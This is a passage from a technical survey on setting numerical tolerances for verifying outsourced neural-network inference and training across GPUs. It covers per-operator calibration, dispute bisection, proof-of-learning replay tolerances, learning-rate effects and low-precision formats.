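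The tolerance should also depend on the size of the activations, because the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their size. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model in which one layer's activations reach about 120,000. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 512 apart at that size, but 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2. An absolute tolerance wide enough to allow one rounding step at 120,000 would accept almost any change to much smaller activations. The verifier therefore needs a relative tolerance, which scales with the activation, as well as an absolute minimum.

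A large discrepancy inside a network may have little effect on the output. The activations that reach 120,000 are in an MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Fuadi and colleagues ran Jais on an NVIDIA and an AMD GPU and found that switching the AMD run from bfloat16 to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the squared logit error by 43%. Switching everything except the MLPs achieved 94% of that reduction. The verifier should therefore set each tolerance from the operator's own honest spread and treat an error's effect on the final answer as a separate question.

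### How TAO calibrates each operator

Yao and colleagues set thresholds for every operator in the model's graph, so the matrix product in one layer has different thresholds from the matrix product in the next. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Trace the model into a graph of operators. Their test models have between 1,000 and 5,000 each. The model's owner publishes cryptographic hashes of the weights and the graph, which prevents later arguments about what the operators are.
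2. Run 50 inputs through the model on four GPU types (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) in 32-bit arithmetic, with the libraries' deterministic settings on, and record the output of every operator.
3. For each operator, each input and each of the six pairs of GPUs, compute the absolute and relative error of every output element. The relative error has a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.
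4. Reduce each set of errors to a percentile profile, which consists of the 1st, 5th, 10th and so on up to the 95th, plus the 99th and 100th.
5. At each percentile, take the largest value over all GPU pairs and inputs.
6. Multiply by 3, and publish the results together with the hashes.

For operator i and percentile p, the threshold on absolute error is

$$\tau_i(p) = 3 \max_{(j,k),\,s} \mathrm{Percentile}_p\big(|y_i^{(j,s)} - y_i^{(k,s)}|\big),$$

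where $y_i^{(j,s)}$ is the operator's output on GPU j for input s. The threshold on relative error has the same form. Each operator ends up with 44 thresholds, and an output passes only if it meets all of them.

Texts of different lengths produce tensors of different sizes, so the verifier can't keep a tolerance for each element and uses percentiles instead. Percentiles also limit tampering that spreads across many elements. Suppose that, across a million outputs, the honest errors have a median of 10^-7, a 99th percentile of 10^-6 and a maximum of 10^-4. A single tolerance of 3 × 10^-4 would let a cheat shift all million outputs by that amount. With percentile tolerances, at least half of them have to stay within 3 × 10^-7. But only the maximum constrains errors above the 99th percentile, so about 10,000 outputs could still move by as much as 3 × 10^-4.

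Taking the maximum over GPU pairs gives one set of thresholds that covers every combination, but these thresholds are wider than necessary when the provider and verifier use the same GPU type. The verifier could keep a separate profile for each pair, and in TAO the provider already declares its device type when it commits to a result. But a dishonest provider would then have a reason to declare whichever GPU had the widest tolerance.

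All four GPUs were made by NVIDIA, so the thresholds may not suit other vendors. Fuadi and colleagues compared one matrix product on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. With each vendor's own library, 14,738 of 15,552 outputs differed. With a kernel that fixed the order in which tiles were added, 15,211 still differed, but when the products were added one at a time, all the outputs matched. They concluded that the two chips accumulate numbers differently inside their matrix instructions, which ordinary software settings do not control. Yao and colleagues would treat a new device as a separate configuration and update the thresholds for it.

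A verifier with only one type of GPU can instead estimate tolerances by perturbing the inputs. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for bugs in distributed training by comparing it with a trusted single-GPU version. It runs the trusted version once normally and once with the inputs randomly perturbed by about the unit roundoff, then uses the differences to set a threshold for each intermediate tensor. The perturbation changes the rounding throughout the network and shows how strongly each layer amplifies small errors. However, both runs use the same kernels on the same GPU, so the thresholds may be too tight for an honest provider whose kernels add in a different order. The method gives a useful first estimate, but exceeding its thresholds is weak evidence of tampering.

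### Stability checks

Yao and colleagues tested whether 50 inputs were enough. For one operator and one percentile, each input gives one value, and they followed the running median of these values as inputs were added. They then calculated four diagnostics relative to the size of the median:

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Limit met by 90% of operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Largest gap between the final median and the running median over the last 10 inputs | 5% |
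| Leave-one-out influence | Largest change in the median from removing one input | 2% |
| Tail adjustment | Largest single step in the running median over the last 10 inputs | 3% |
| Rolling variability | Standard deviation of medians taken over windows of 10 inputs | 11% |

These figures cover the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles of the errors. They show that an operator's typical honest error stabilizes quickly, but they give little information about the thresholds, because a threshold depends on the largest of the 50 values rather than their median.

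For example, suppose 49 inputs give errors between 0.9 × 10^-6 and 1.1 × 10^-6, and one gives 10^-5. Removing the unusual input barely changes the median error, so the operator looks stable. But it lowers the threshold by a factor of nine, from 3 × 10^-5 to 3.3 × 10^-6.

For each of an operator's 44 thresholds, a new honest input has up to a 1 in 51 chance of exceeding the largest of 50 earlier values. Without the factor of 3, an honest run of a 1,000-operator model could therefore exceed hundreds of its 44,000 thresholds. The factor probably prevents most of these false alarms, but the diagnostics don't show whether it does. A better test would be to set the maxima from 40 of the inputs and measure how far the other 10 exceed them. If they almost never exceeded the maxima by more than 50%, a factor of 3 would leave a comfortable margin.

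### Measured errors and false disputes

In BERT-large (a text model), Qwen3-8B (a language model) and ResNet-152 (an image classifier), the average error between GPUs was typically 10^-6 to 10^-5. It stayed flat from the first operator to the last, except for sharp spikes at a few operators. A global tolerance would have to be higher than the tallest spike, which is another argument against using one.

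Yao and colleagues also compared the measured errors with the theoretical bounds for the same operators:

| Model | Measured errors | Theoretical bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 10^-6 or less for 80% of operators | About 10^-3 for 69% of operators |
| Qwen3-8B | Mostly 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Mostly 10^-3 to 10^-2 |
| ResNet-152 | About 10^-5 | About 10^-5, with a longer tail |

For the two transformers, the measured errors are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. This gap let a few attacks on Qwen3-8B change the model's answer while staying within the bounds, while none succeeded against the empirical thresholds. For ResNet-152, the measured errors are close to the bounds, so a verifier gains little from calibrating that model and could rely on the bounds, which need no sample of honest runs.

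The full protocol raised no disputes on 1,000 honest inputs. By the rule of three, the false accusation rate is probably below about 0.3% for inputs and GPUs like those tested. At 0.3%, a provider whose work is checked 100,000 times a day would face 300 false disputes a day. Yao and colleagues also report no disputes at the tightest setting they tried, which appears to be the raw maxima without the factor of 3.

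That result may seem surprising, since an honest run has many thresholds it could exceed by chance. It probably arose because a dispute starts only when the model's final output is out of tolerance. The 1,000 honest inputs therefore mainly tested the output thresholds and are much weaker evidence about the thousands of thresholds inside the network.

### Comparing operators from agreed inputs

When two machines each run the whole network, the difference they show at one operator includes errors from all the operators before it. Let the provider's kernel compute $f_P$ on input h, and the verifier's kernel compute $f_V$ on its own slightly different input h′. The difference between their outputs has two parts:

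$$f_V(h') - f_P(h) = \underbrace{f_V(h') - f_V(h)}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{f_V(h) - f_P(h)}_{\text{local}} .$$

If the verifier runs its own kernel on the provider's input h, the inherited error is zero, and the verifier can judge the operator on its local error alone.

Jiang and colleagues use this to find bugs. In one case, a wrong mask selected the wrong word embeddings at the start of the network, and the activations and gradients of almost every later layer then differed from the trusted version. TTrace overwrites the inputs of every module with the same tensors in both versions, so an error in one module can't reach the next. Only the embedding module then stood out. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

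Storing and comparing every intermediate tensor for every request would be expensive, so Yao and colleagues look for the disputed operator only when the final output is out of tolerance:

1. The provider cuts the graph into N consecutive slices and commits to the tensors that enter and leave each one.
2. The verifier recomputes the slices and picks the first one with an output that exceeds its thresholds. By doing so, it accepts all the earlier slices, and with them the inputs to the one it picked.
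3. The provider cuts that slice into N pieces, and they repeat the process until a single operator remains.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of operators. BERT-large needed about 11 rounds with two slices per round and about 3 with twelve or more. With two slices, the verifier's total work ranged from 0.39 to 1.24 times that of a full forward pass across the four models tested. The first round, which covers the largest part of the graph, takes most of the time.

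At the end of the search, both sides agree on the operator and its inputs, so only that operator's own error should remain. TAO's thresholds seem to be wider than this requires, because calibration runs the whole model on each GPU and so includes errors inherited from earlier operators. Since errors did not grow with depth, the extra width may be small for most operators, but it could be substantial where a layer amplifies errors in its inputs. The verifier could calibrate a second profile by recording each operator's inputs on one GPU and feeding them to the same operator on the other three. It would use the full-run profile for the search, where errors build up within a slice, and the tighter profile for the final check.

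Using only the tighter profile would lead the search to the wrong operator. In the invented example at the start of this section, an honest matrix product can be off by 10^-4. The GELU that follows inherits an error of roughly that size, far above its own tolerance of 3 × 10^-7, so the verifier would flag the GELU even though both operators were computed honestly.

The search can also miss an operator that was tampered with. Suppose a cheater shifts the matrix product by 2 × 10^-4, which is within its tolerance, and the shift pushes a later operator over its threshold. The search skips the matrix product and stops at the later operator. That operator is correct for the inputs the verifier has accepted, so the cheater passes.

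*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of whether later tokens leak into earlier outputs. The test planted leaks of various sizes in a middle layer and looked for the layer with a difference above 10^-6. It identified the right layer for leaks as small as 10^-5 in four models and as small as 10^-7 in a fifth. In a sixth, LFM2-1.2B, it identified layer 11 instead of layer 8 for every leak size up to 0.1, and found the right layer only when the leak was 1.0. A verifier should plant errors of known size in its own model to measure how large they must be for the search to identify the right operator.

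Operators that make a choice, such as picking the highest logit, need a rule as well as a tolerance, because a logit difference within the tolerance can change the choice. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a tie-break in advance, such as always taking the first of the nearly tied candidates. But honest runs can still disagree about which candidates are nearly tied. If the cut-off is a gap of 0.01, one run may have a gap of 0.0099 and another 0.0101. It is simpler for the verifier to check the choice exactly, using the provider's committed logits.

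### An earlier approach: recording rounding directions

In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues removed the numerical differences between GPUs instead of tolerating them. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits. If a value is close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, the verifier's GPU might round it the other way, so the trainer records the direction for the verifier to follow. Each type of layer has its own threshold for how close a value must be to be recorded.

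Two neighbouring 32-bit numbers can be written as 0 and 1 if the gap between them is the unit. If the trainer gets 0.48 and the verifier gets 0.52, the trainer rounds to 0 and records "down". The verifier would have rounded to 1, but it follows the record and also rounds to 0.

If the verifier copied every rounding direction, it would introduce new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 0.02 and rounds down to 0, while the verifier gets −0.02. The verifier would round up to 0 on its own, matching the trainer, but following a "down" record would give −1. The trainer therefore records "ignore" unless the value is further than a threshold, τ, from the number it rounds to.

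Unlike a tolerance, this τ gets smaller as the divergence between GPUs grows. The midpoint is half a unit from the rounded number, and the trainer records a direction for values in a zone within 0.5 − τ of the midpoint. If two GPUs can differ by a lot, a value well away from the midpoint on one GPU may fall on the opposite side on the second, so the zone has to be wide and τ small. To set τ for a layer, Srivastava and colleagues ran many random inputs on pairs of GPUs, collected the cases that rounded in opposite directions, and searched for the largest τ that still covered all of them.

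| Layer | τ, in units of 2^-23 | Width of the recording zone (0.5 − τ) | Share of values with a recorded direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D convolution | 0.305 | 0.195 | 39% |
| Linear (matrix product) | 0.465 | 0.035 | 7% |
| Batch and layer normalisation | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

The last column assumes that values are spread evenly between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. The order of the operators agrees with Sarkar's measurements, in which matrix products also needed much wider tolerances than normalisation. The zones are surprisingly wide for 64-bit arithmetic. For convolution, the width is a relative error of about 2 × 10^-8, roughly 200 million times the 64-bit unit roundoff, so it probably comes from a few outputs whose terms cancelled almost to zero.

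The verifier rarely needed the records. It made about 25 corrections per training step for a ResNet-50 image classifier and about 21 for GPT-2, at most 9 for every 100 million recorded values. Corrections became less frequent when the trainer rounded to fewer bits, and the reported average reached zero at 27 bits. But each bit dropped should only about halve the chance that the trainer's and verifier's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding midpoint. A long run would therefore probably still need an occasional correction, and one uncorrected value is enough to make the final weights differ.

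The main drawback is storage, because the trainer can't tell in advance which records the verifier will need. For GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the compressed log took about 20 MB for a training step of 512 tokens, or 39 KB per token. At that rate, fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would produce about 3.9 TB. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. Per-operator tolerances don't need the log or the 64-bit arithmetic, but they leave a small discrepancy at every operator, and in training those discrepancies carry over into the next step's weights.

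## Setting tolerances across training steps

A verifier who replays a segment of k training steps needs to know how fast an honest discrepancy grows from step to step. They also need to know how far training moved the weights over the segment, because the same discrepancy may be negligible early in a run and large near the end.

### The original rule

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) has a verifier replay training between saved checkpoints. The trainer also records which examples are in each batch and a signature of the data. The verifier has to set the tolerance τ beforehand, and a suitable value depends on the hardware, the model, the dataset, the learning rate (which scales each update) and the number of steps k between checkpoints.

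Any τ between the largest honest discrepancy and d_ref, the distance between two independently trained models, satisfies their rule. They tested it on a ResNet-20 image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. Each figure below is the largest honest discrepancy divided by d_ref:

| What the verifier replayed | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
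| The whole run in one go | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.914 |
| The whole run, with deterministic library settings | 0.582 | 0.569 | 0.307 | 0.460 |

A full replay from the same starting weights and the same batches produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be, so no tolerance could have distinguished the two. Deterministic settings roughly halved the distance for this model, but not for a larger ResNet-50, and they reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch (one pass through the data, here 390 steps) reduced the discrepancy more than the deterministic settings did and kept it well below d_ref. The learning rate made little difference until it reached 1, when the discrepancy jumped.

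For single steps, the rule allows any τ between 0.001 and 1 times d_ref, a thousandfold range. As a shortcut, Jia and colleagues also suggest setting τ to the average size of a few gradient updates. This is far too loose for short segments, because when the tolerance is as large as the update, a match is no evidence that the step took place.

### How the discrepancy grows over a segment

Jia and colleagues prove that if the hardware noise at each step is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the entropy of the run grows in proportion to the number of steps. Entropy here measures how many different paths training could take. This explains why long replays diverge, but the theorem does not give the distance between two paths, which a verifier needs.

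A simple model does. Suppose each step adds a new error of size e to the weights and multiplies the existing discrepancy by a:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = a\,\Delta_t + e_t .$$

There are three cases to compare:

1. If a = 1 and the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the discrepancy after k steps is typically e√k.
2. If a = 1 and the errors all have the same sign, they add up to ke.
3. If a is above 1 and the errors have the same sign, the total is $e\,(a^k-1)/(a-1)$.

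With e = 10^-7 and k = 100, the first case gives 10^-6 and the second gives 10^-5. If each step multiplies the accumulated error by 1.05, the third gives 2.6 × 10^-4, because 1.05^100 is about 131.5. The same per-step error therefore leads to tolerances that differ by up to a factor of 260.

The amplification comes from the shape of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a discrepancy along a direction of curvature h by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, this factor is 1.05 for a curvature of −0.5 and 0.95 for a curvature of +0.5. In the direction with positive curvature, the discrepancy levels off at about 20e, or 2 × 10^-6, even if all the errors have the same sign. A real network has directions of both kinds, so parts of the discrepancy shrink while others grow, and the growing parts dominate over a long segment.

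Jia and colleagues' two l2 figures are some evidence of this kind of growth. If single-step errors of 0.001 were independent and nothing amplified them, they would add up to about 0.001 × √78,000 = 0.28 over 78,000 steps, but the measured figure was 0.955. The one-step figure is imprecise (it was reported as 0.001 ± 0.001), but even 0.002 per step would give only 0.56.

A verifier can tell which case applies by replaying honest segments of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps and plotting the discrepancy against the number of steps, k, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 0.5 indicates random errors, and a slope of 1 indicates errors that add up in the same direction. If the curve bends upwards, the steps are amplifying earlier errors, and the verifier should not extrapolate to longer segments.

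### Storage against tolerance

A run of N steps that saves a checkpoint of size S every k steps needs about NS/k of storage. Doubling k halves the storage but raises the required tolerance by a factor that depends on how errors grow. The table assumes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps, again with a per-step error of 10^-7. Each checkpoint takes 84 GB because it stores every weight and the optimizer's two running averages for that weight as 32-bit numbers.

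| k | Storage | Random errors | Errors that add | Errors that add, amplified by 1.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 84 TB | 3.2 × 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.3 × 10^-6 |
| 50 | 17 TB | 7.1 × 10^-7 | 5.0 × 10^-6 | 2.1 × 10^-5 |
| 100 | 8.4 TB | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-5 | 2.6 × 10^-4 |
| 200 | 4.2 TB | 1.4 × 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-5 | 3.5 × 10^-2 |

Going from 100 to 200 steps saves 4.2 TB. It raises the tolerance by a factor of 1.4 if errors are random and 2 if they add, which may be an acceptable trade-off. If errors are amplified, the tolerance rises by a factor of about 130, to a third of a typical weight of 0.1, which makes the check useless.

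A longer segment also moves the weights further, which partly offsets the looser tolerance. If successive updates point the same way, the movement grows in proportion to k, and random errors become a smaller share of it. If the updates are mostly noise from the choice of batches, the movement grows only as √k and the share stays the same. A longer segment therefore doesn't necessarily make it harder to catch a trainer who skipped most of the work, but it does make it harder to catch a small change at a single step. This is particularly true near the end of the segment, where the change has little time to grow but the honest errors have already accumulated.

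### Following the learning-rate schedule

Most training runs vary the learning rate. It typically rises from near zero during a short warm-up, then falls gradually towards the end. The updates grow and shrink with the learning rate, but some rounding errors do not.

When the optimizer adds an update to a 32-bit weight of 0.1, the result picks up a rounding error of up to about 6 × 10^-9, however small the update is. If the update is 10^-4, the error is at most 0.006% of it. Late in training, when the update may be only 10^-6, the error can reach 0.6% of it. The relative discrepancy can therefore grow a hundredfold even with an honest trainer and the same hardware.

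A fixed absolute tolerance therefore becomes too loose as the updates shrink, while a purely relative one eventually becomes too tight. The verifier can combine the two:

$$\tau_t = \underbrace{\sqrt{k}\,u\,\lVert W_t\rVert}_{\text{storage rounding}} + \underbrace{\rho\,\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_t\rVert}_{\text{share of the movement}} .$$

For the same weight of 0.1, with k = 100 and an invented ρ of 10^-3, the first term is 6 × 10^-8 throughout training. Early on, 100 updates of 10^-4 in the same direction move the weight by 10^-2, so the tolerance is about 10^-5. Late in training, the weight moves by 10^-4 and the tolerance falls to 1.6 × 10^-7. If the verifier kept the early tolerance, it would accept errors as large as 10% of the late movement. If the learning rate fell by another factor of 100, a tolerance without the first term would be 10^-9, and rounding error alone would exceed it and cause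 false accusations.

The verifier should measure the movement in this formula from its own replay. If the formula used the trainer's claimed movement, a trainer could loosen the tolerance by claiming a larger movement.

Warm-up brings a second difficulty if the optimizer is Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical recent size of its gradient. At the first step there is no history, so the update is

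$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon},$$

where g is the gradient and ε is a small constant, usually 10^-8. Suppose a gradient should be zero, but rounding leaves 10^-7 on one GPU and −10^-7 on another. The two updates are +0.91η and −0.91η, so the discrepancy is nearly twice a full update. A small warm-up learning rate shrinks it in absolute terms, but not as a share of the update. The effect fades once the running average of squared gradients reflects many batches.

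Optimizer state also links the errors at different steps. With momentum of 0.9, each update includes 0.9 times the previous one, so a gradient error at one step keeps moving the weights in later steps, and its total effect is ten times its immediate one. This conflicts with the assumption that noise is independent from step to step. The verifier should compare both the weights and the optimizer state at the end of a segment, because the next replay starts from both.

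### The smallest tolerance for each step

The main critique of the fixed tolerance comes from a group that includes several of the original authors. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, call the assumption of identical noise at every step oversimplified, and let the tolerance depend on the current weights and hyperparameters. For a given step t, let g be the update that an honest trainer computes, which varies with the hardware noise, and let ḡ be its mean. The share of honest updates within δ of the mean is

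$$F_t(\delta) = P\big(\lVert g - \bar g\rVert \le \delta\big).$$

Fang and colleagues prove that for any required acceptance rate p, there is a smallest δ with F_t(δ) = p. The proof runs as follows:

1. Assume the updates follow a continuous distribution, so that no single value has a positive probability.
2. A ball of radius zero then contains no probability, and a very large ball contains nearly all of it.
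3. F_t has no jumps, so it passes through p somewhere in between.
4. The radii at which it equals p form a closed set, which has a smallest member.

The result covers all the commonly used distances, including cosine. In practice, δ is a percentile of the honest spread at that step, such as the 99.9th. Floating-point updates are discrete, so the continuity assumption does not strictly hold, but the percentile still exists.

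Suppose the 99.9% tolerance is 10^-5 at step 1,000 and 10^-7 at step 90,000. A fixed tolerance that accepts honest work at both steps must be at least 10^-5, which is 100 times looser than necessary at step 90,000. Fang and colleagues argue that a trainer can use this slack to claim an update that points in a different direction from the one the verifier reproduces, and still stay within the tolerance. They also demonstrated forged proofs that passed the original check. Lowering the fixed tolerance would remove the slack, but it would also reject honest steps elsewhere in the run.

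A second theorem shows that if tampered updates follow a known distribution, there is a largest tolerance that keeps the missed-fraud rate below a chosen limit. If that tolerance is smaller than the one honest trainers need, no tolerance meets both requirements. This theorem is harder to use than the first because a cheater chooses the updates and need not follow the distribution the verifier assumes.

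Neither theorem gives a way to compute the tolerance, and Fang and colleagues call this an open problem. By the ranking argument for calibration sets, the verifier would need about 1,000 honest examples for each phase of training to accept 99.9% of honest segments. The verifier also has no access to the mean update, only to its own replay, which has errors too.

Their practical suggestion is to scale the tolerance with the update:

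$$\lVert g-g'\rVert < \alpha \min\big(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert g'\rVert\big),$$

where g is the trainer's update and g′ the verifier's. This limits the angle between the two as well as their distance. The largest possible angle is 2 arcsin(α/2), which is 5.7° for α = 0.1 and 60° for α = 1. Fang and colleagues report that α = 1 defeated every known attack, including their own. That is encouraging, but a limit of 60° is still very loose, and none of those attacks was designed to get past it.

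Fang and colleagues also argue that the verifier has to set k, because a trainer who can choose a long segment also gets a loose tolerance. They point to an earlier experiment with k = 100 and a tolerance of 10% of d_ref, which lets the weights drift by that much in 100 steps. Jia and colleagues check only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that fraud produces large jumps. Fang and colleagues object that the trainer knows this rule in advance, so passing the check is weak evidence about the remaining updates. Later schemes pick segments at random after the trainer has committed to all of them.

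### Dividing by the segment's movement

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, apply the scaling idea to scientific work in which one researcher trains a model and another checks it. For each replayed segment, the verifier computes

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat w - w \rVert},$$

where w is the committed starting point, w′ the trainer's claimed end and ŵ the verifier's own. An error of 0.01 means that the claimed end is off by 1% of the distance the segment travelled, so the verifier can compare segments from different phases of training.

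To set the tolerance, the verifier trains a reference model of its own, replays segments of that run and takes

$$\tau = \max\big(10 \times \text{largest honest error},\ 10^{-4}\big).$$

The floor of 10^-4 matters when the verifier's own replays match exactly or almost exactly, because without it the verifier could reject a trainer over one rounding difference.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters: a plain feed-forward classifier, a convolutional image classifier and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input). The verifier replayed 10 random segments of 50 steps from each submitted run. It also ran a statistical test for unusual gradients, but the replay was the main check.

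| | Feed-forward | Convolutional | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Runs with flipped gradient signs accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with corrupted training data accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runs with 10% of steps invented accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Runs with 30% of steps invented accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Runs with 50% of steps invented accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
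| F1 score | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |

F1 combines the share of rejected runs that were fraudulent with the share of fraudulent runs that the verifier rejected. A verifier who rejected every run would have scored 0.40 in these tests.

Most of the accepted frauds passed because the verifier never drew an invented segment, rather than because of the tolerance. If a tenth of the segments are invented, 10 random draws miss all of them about 35% of the time (0.9^10). For the convolutional network, 22 of 45 such runs passed the replay check, and in 21 of them the verifier had not drawn an invented segment. In the other run, the verifier drew a segment in which the trainer had computed 35 of the 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

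The convolutional results show that the largest error in a single reference run is too unstable to set a tolerance, even with a wide margin. GPU convolutions do not always repeat exactly, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on which reference run the verifier had trained. The tolerance is ten times the largest honest error, so that error must have ranged from 0.5% to 8.4% of the segment's movement. With a tolerance of 0.84, a segment can be wrong by 84% of its movement and still pass. Yet about 3% of honest runs failed the replay check, so a few honest errors were more than ten times the largest one the verifier had found in its own run. These false accusations disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the tests for the middle-sized networks with newly trained references, and using several reference runs would make the tolerance more stable.

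The zero rates for the other two networks come from 135 honest runs each. If those runs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 2%, but each verifier's tolerance applied to 15 runs, so there were only nine separate tolerances per network. Nguyen and colleagues report a single learning rate, 0.001, so the tests don't show how the rule performs when updates shrink by a factor of 100. If the trainer and verifier use different types of GPU, the verifier's replays of its own run don't include the error caused by that difference.

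Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 without lengthening the segments. At the end of each epoch, the trainer publishes a cryptographic commitment to that epoch's checkpoints, keeps the segments that the verifier draws and deletes the rest. However, a trainer who watches the draws knows when the verifier has made all ten, and can then fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. The reference run also takes a lot of computation, and the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining the model, so it makes most sense when one verifier checks many submissions.

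### Comparing gradients at the end of the segment

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, designed a check for outsourced fine-tuning on mixed hardware, and compare gradients instead of weights. They argue that clipping and scaling in the optimizer can shrink the trace that tampering leaves in the weights. The verifier does the following for each segment:

1. Load the trainer's committed weights and optimizer state from the start of the segment.
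2. Replay the k steps to reach its own end point, W′.
3. Compute the gradient at W′ and again at the trainer's claimed end point, W, using the same batch and the same GPU.
4. Take the absolute and relative difference for each entry, and reduce each set to 23 percentiles.
5. Accept only if all 46 values are within their thresholds.

Because both gradients come from the same machine, their difference mainly reflects the difference between the two sets of weights. For small discrepancies,

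$$\nabla L(W') - \nabla L(W) \approx H\,(W'-W),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The check therefore gives most weight to discrepancies in directions where the loss curves sharply. A change in a direction where the loss on that batch is flat would barely register, and Su and colleagues claim to detect only deviations that are visible in the gradients. Their verifier does check that the optimizer states are consistent, but they leave attacks aimed directly at those states out of scope.

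To set the thresholds, Su and colleagues replay a few honest segments on different GPUs and record the largest difference for each gradient entry. They then take percentiles over the entries and multiply by 3. TAO calibrates operators in a similar way, but takes percentiles first and then the largest value. Su and colleagues' order always gives equal or looser thresholds, because the largest differences for different entries may come from different GPUs or segments.

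Su and colleagues calibrated on nine NVIDIA GPU types and one from AMD, with a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion). Honest gradient differences were larger early in training and then decreased, so they calibrate on the first steps and keep those thresholds for the rest of the run. This protects honest trainers but leaves the thresholds looser than necessary later in training, which is the kind of slack that Fang and colleagues warned about.

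| Test on honest segments | Rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Thresholds from the first 100 steps, without the factor of 3, on the next 3,000 steps | At most 0.433% |
| With the factor of 3, different trained layers or maximum input lengths | At most 0.1% |
| With the factor of 3, thresholds from one GPU used on another | 0% |
| With the factor of 3, thresholds from mathematics data used on general instructions | 1.1% |
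| The reverse of the previous test | 0% |

In six of the seven configurations behind the first row, the relative thresholds rejected more honest steps than the absolute ones did. This is consistent with gradients shrinking during training while part of the rounding error stays the same size. The 3,000 steps cover only the start of a long run, so they do not show what happens after the learning rate has decayed.

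These rates are for single segments, but Su and colleagues use 0.5% as the chance of falsely accusing a trainer over a whole job. In one of their recommended settings, the verifier checks 25 segments per job. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be about 10% at a rate of 0.433% per segment, and 24% at 1.1%. Applying the factor of 3 should lower the 10% figure a lot, but the 24% figure already includes it.

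Su and colleagues tested ordinary cheating by dropping one of every ten parts of a batch, reusing old gradients, computing in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, and altering the input data. The thresholds detected every case. With k = 1, the gradient differences were typically 700 to 2 million times the thresholds.

A harder test assumed a trainer who knew the thresholds and pushed the model towards wrong answers as strongly as they allowed. The targets were 100 inputs for which the model's two best answers were nearly tied. For comparison, Su and colleagues ran the same test against an l2 tolerance on the weights, set at the largest honest distance. The table gives the share of answers that the trainer managed to change:

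| k | BERT-large, l2 | Qwen3-4B, l2 | ResNet-152, l2 | All three, gradient percentiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Increasing k saves storage, but in the l2 columns each increase also raises the largest honest distance, which gives the trainer more room to tamper. The gradient thresholds didn't show this effect at any k. Zero successes in 100 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and these attacks were all of one type, on small parts of each model. The language-model tests mostly covered a single matrix of 24.9 million weights, and errors have less chance to grow when fine-tuning one matrix than when training a whole network.

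With k = 2,000, a million-step run on that matrix needs 46 GiB of checkpoints instead of 91 TiB. If a committee of five verifiers checks 5% of the segments, total computation is 14.3% higher than for unverified training. Su and colleagues recommend choosing the largest k at which both the false rejection rate and the strongest attack that fits within the thresholds stay below limits fixed in advance. Both quantities can change with the learning rate, so the verifier should measure them during warm-up, in the middle of the run and near the end before choosing k.

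## Adjusting for low-precision formats and stochastic rounding

Most of the tolerances in the last two sections apply to 32-bit arithmetic, but large models usually run in 16-bit formats, and some training now uses 8 or 4 bits. As the number of bits falls, the distribution of honest discrepancies changes in shape as well as size. Training in the shortest formats also often uses deliberately random rounding, which makes honest runs disagree far more often.

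### How coarsely each format rounds

In the table, fp32 is the 32-bit format, and fp16 and bf16 (bfloat16) are the two common 16-bit formats. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three stored mantissa bits, and the names E5M2 and E2M1 follow the same pattern.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | As a percentage | nu for a sum of 4,096 terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fp32 | 2^-24 | 0.000006% | 0.0002 |
| fp16 | 2^-11 | 0.05% | 2 |
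| bf16 | 2^-8 | 0.4% | 16 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 2^-4 | 6% | 256 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 2^-3 | 12.5% | 512 |
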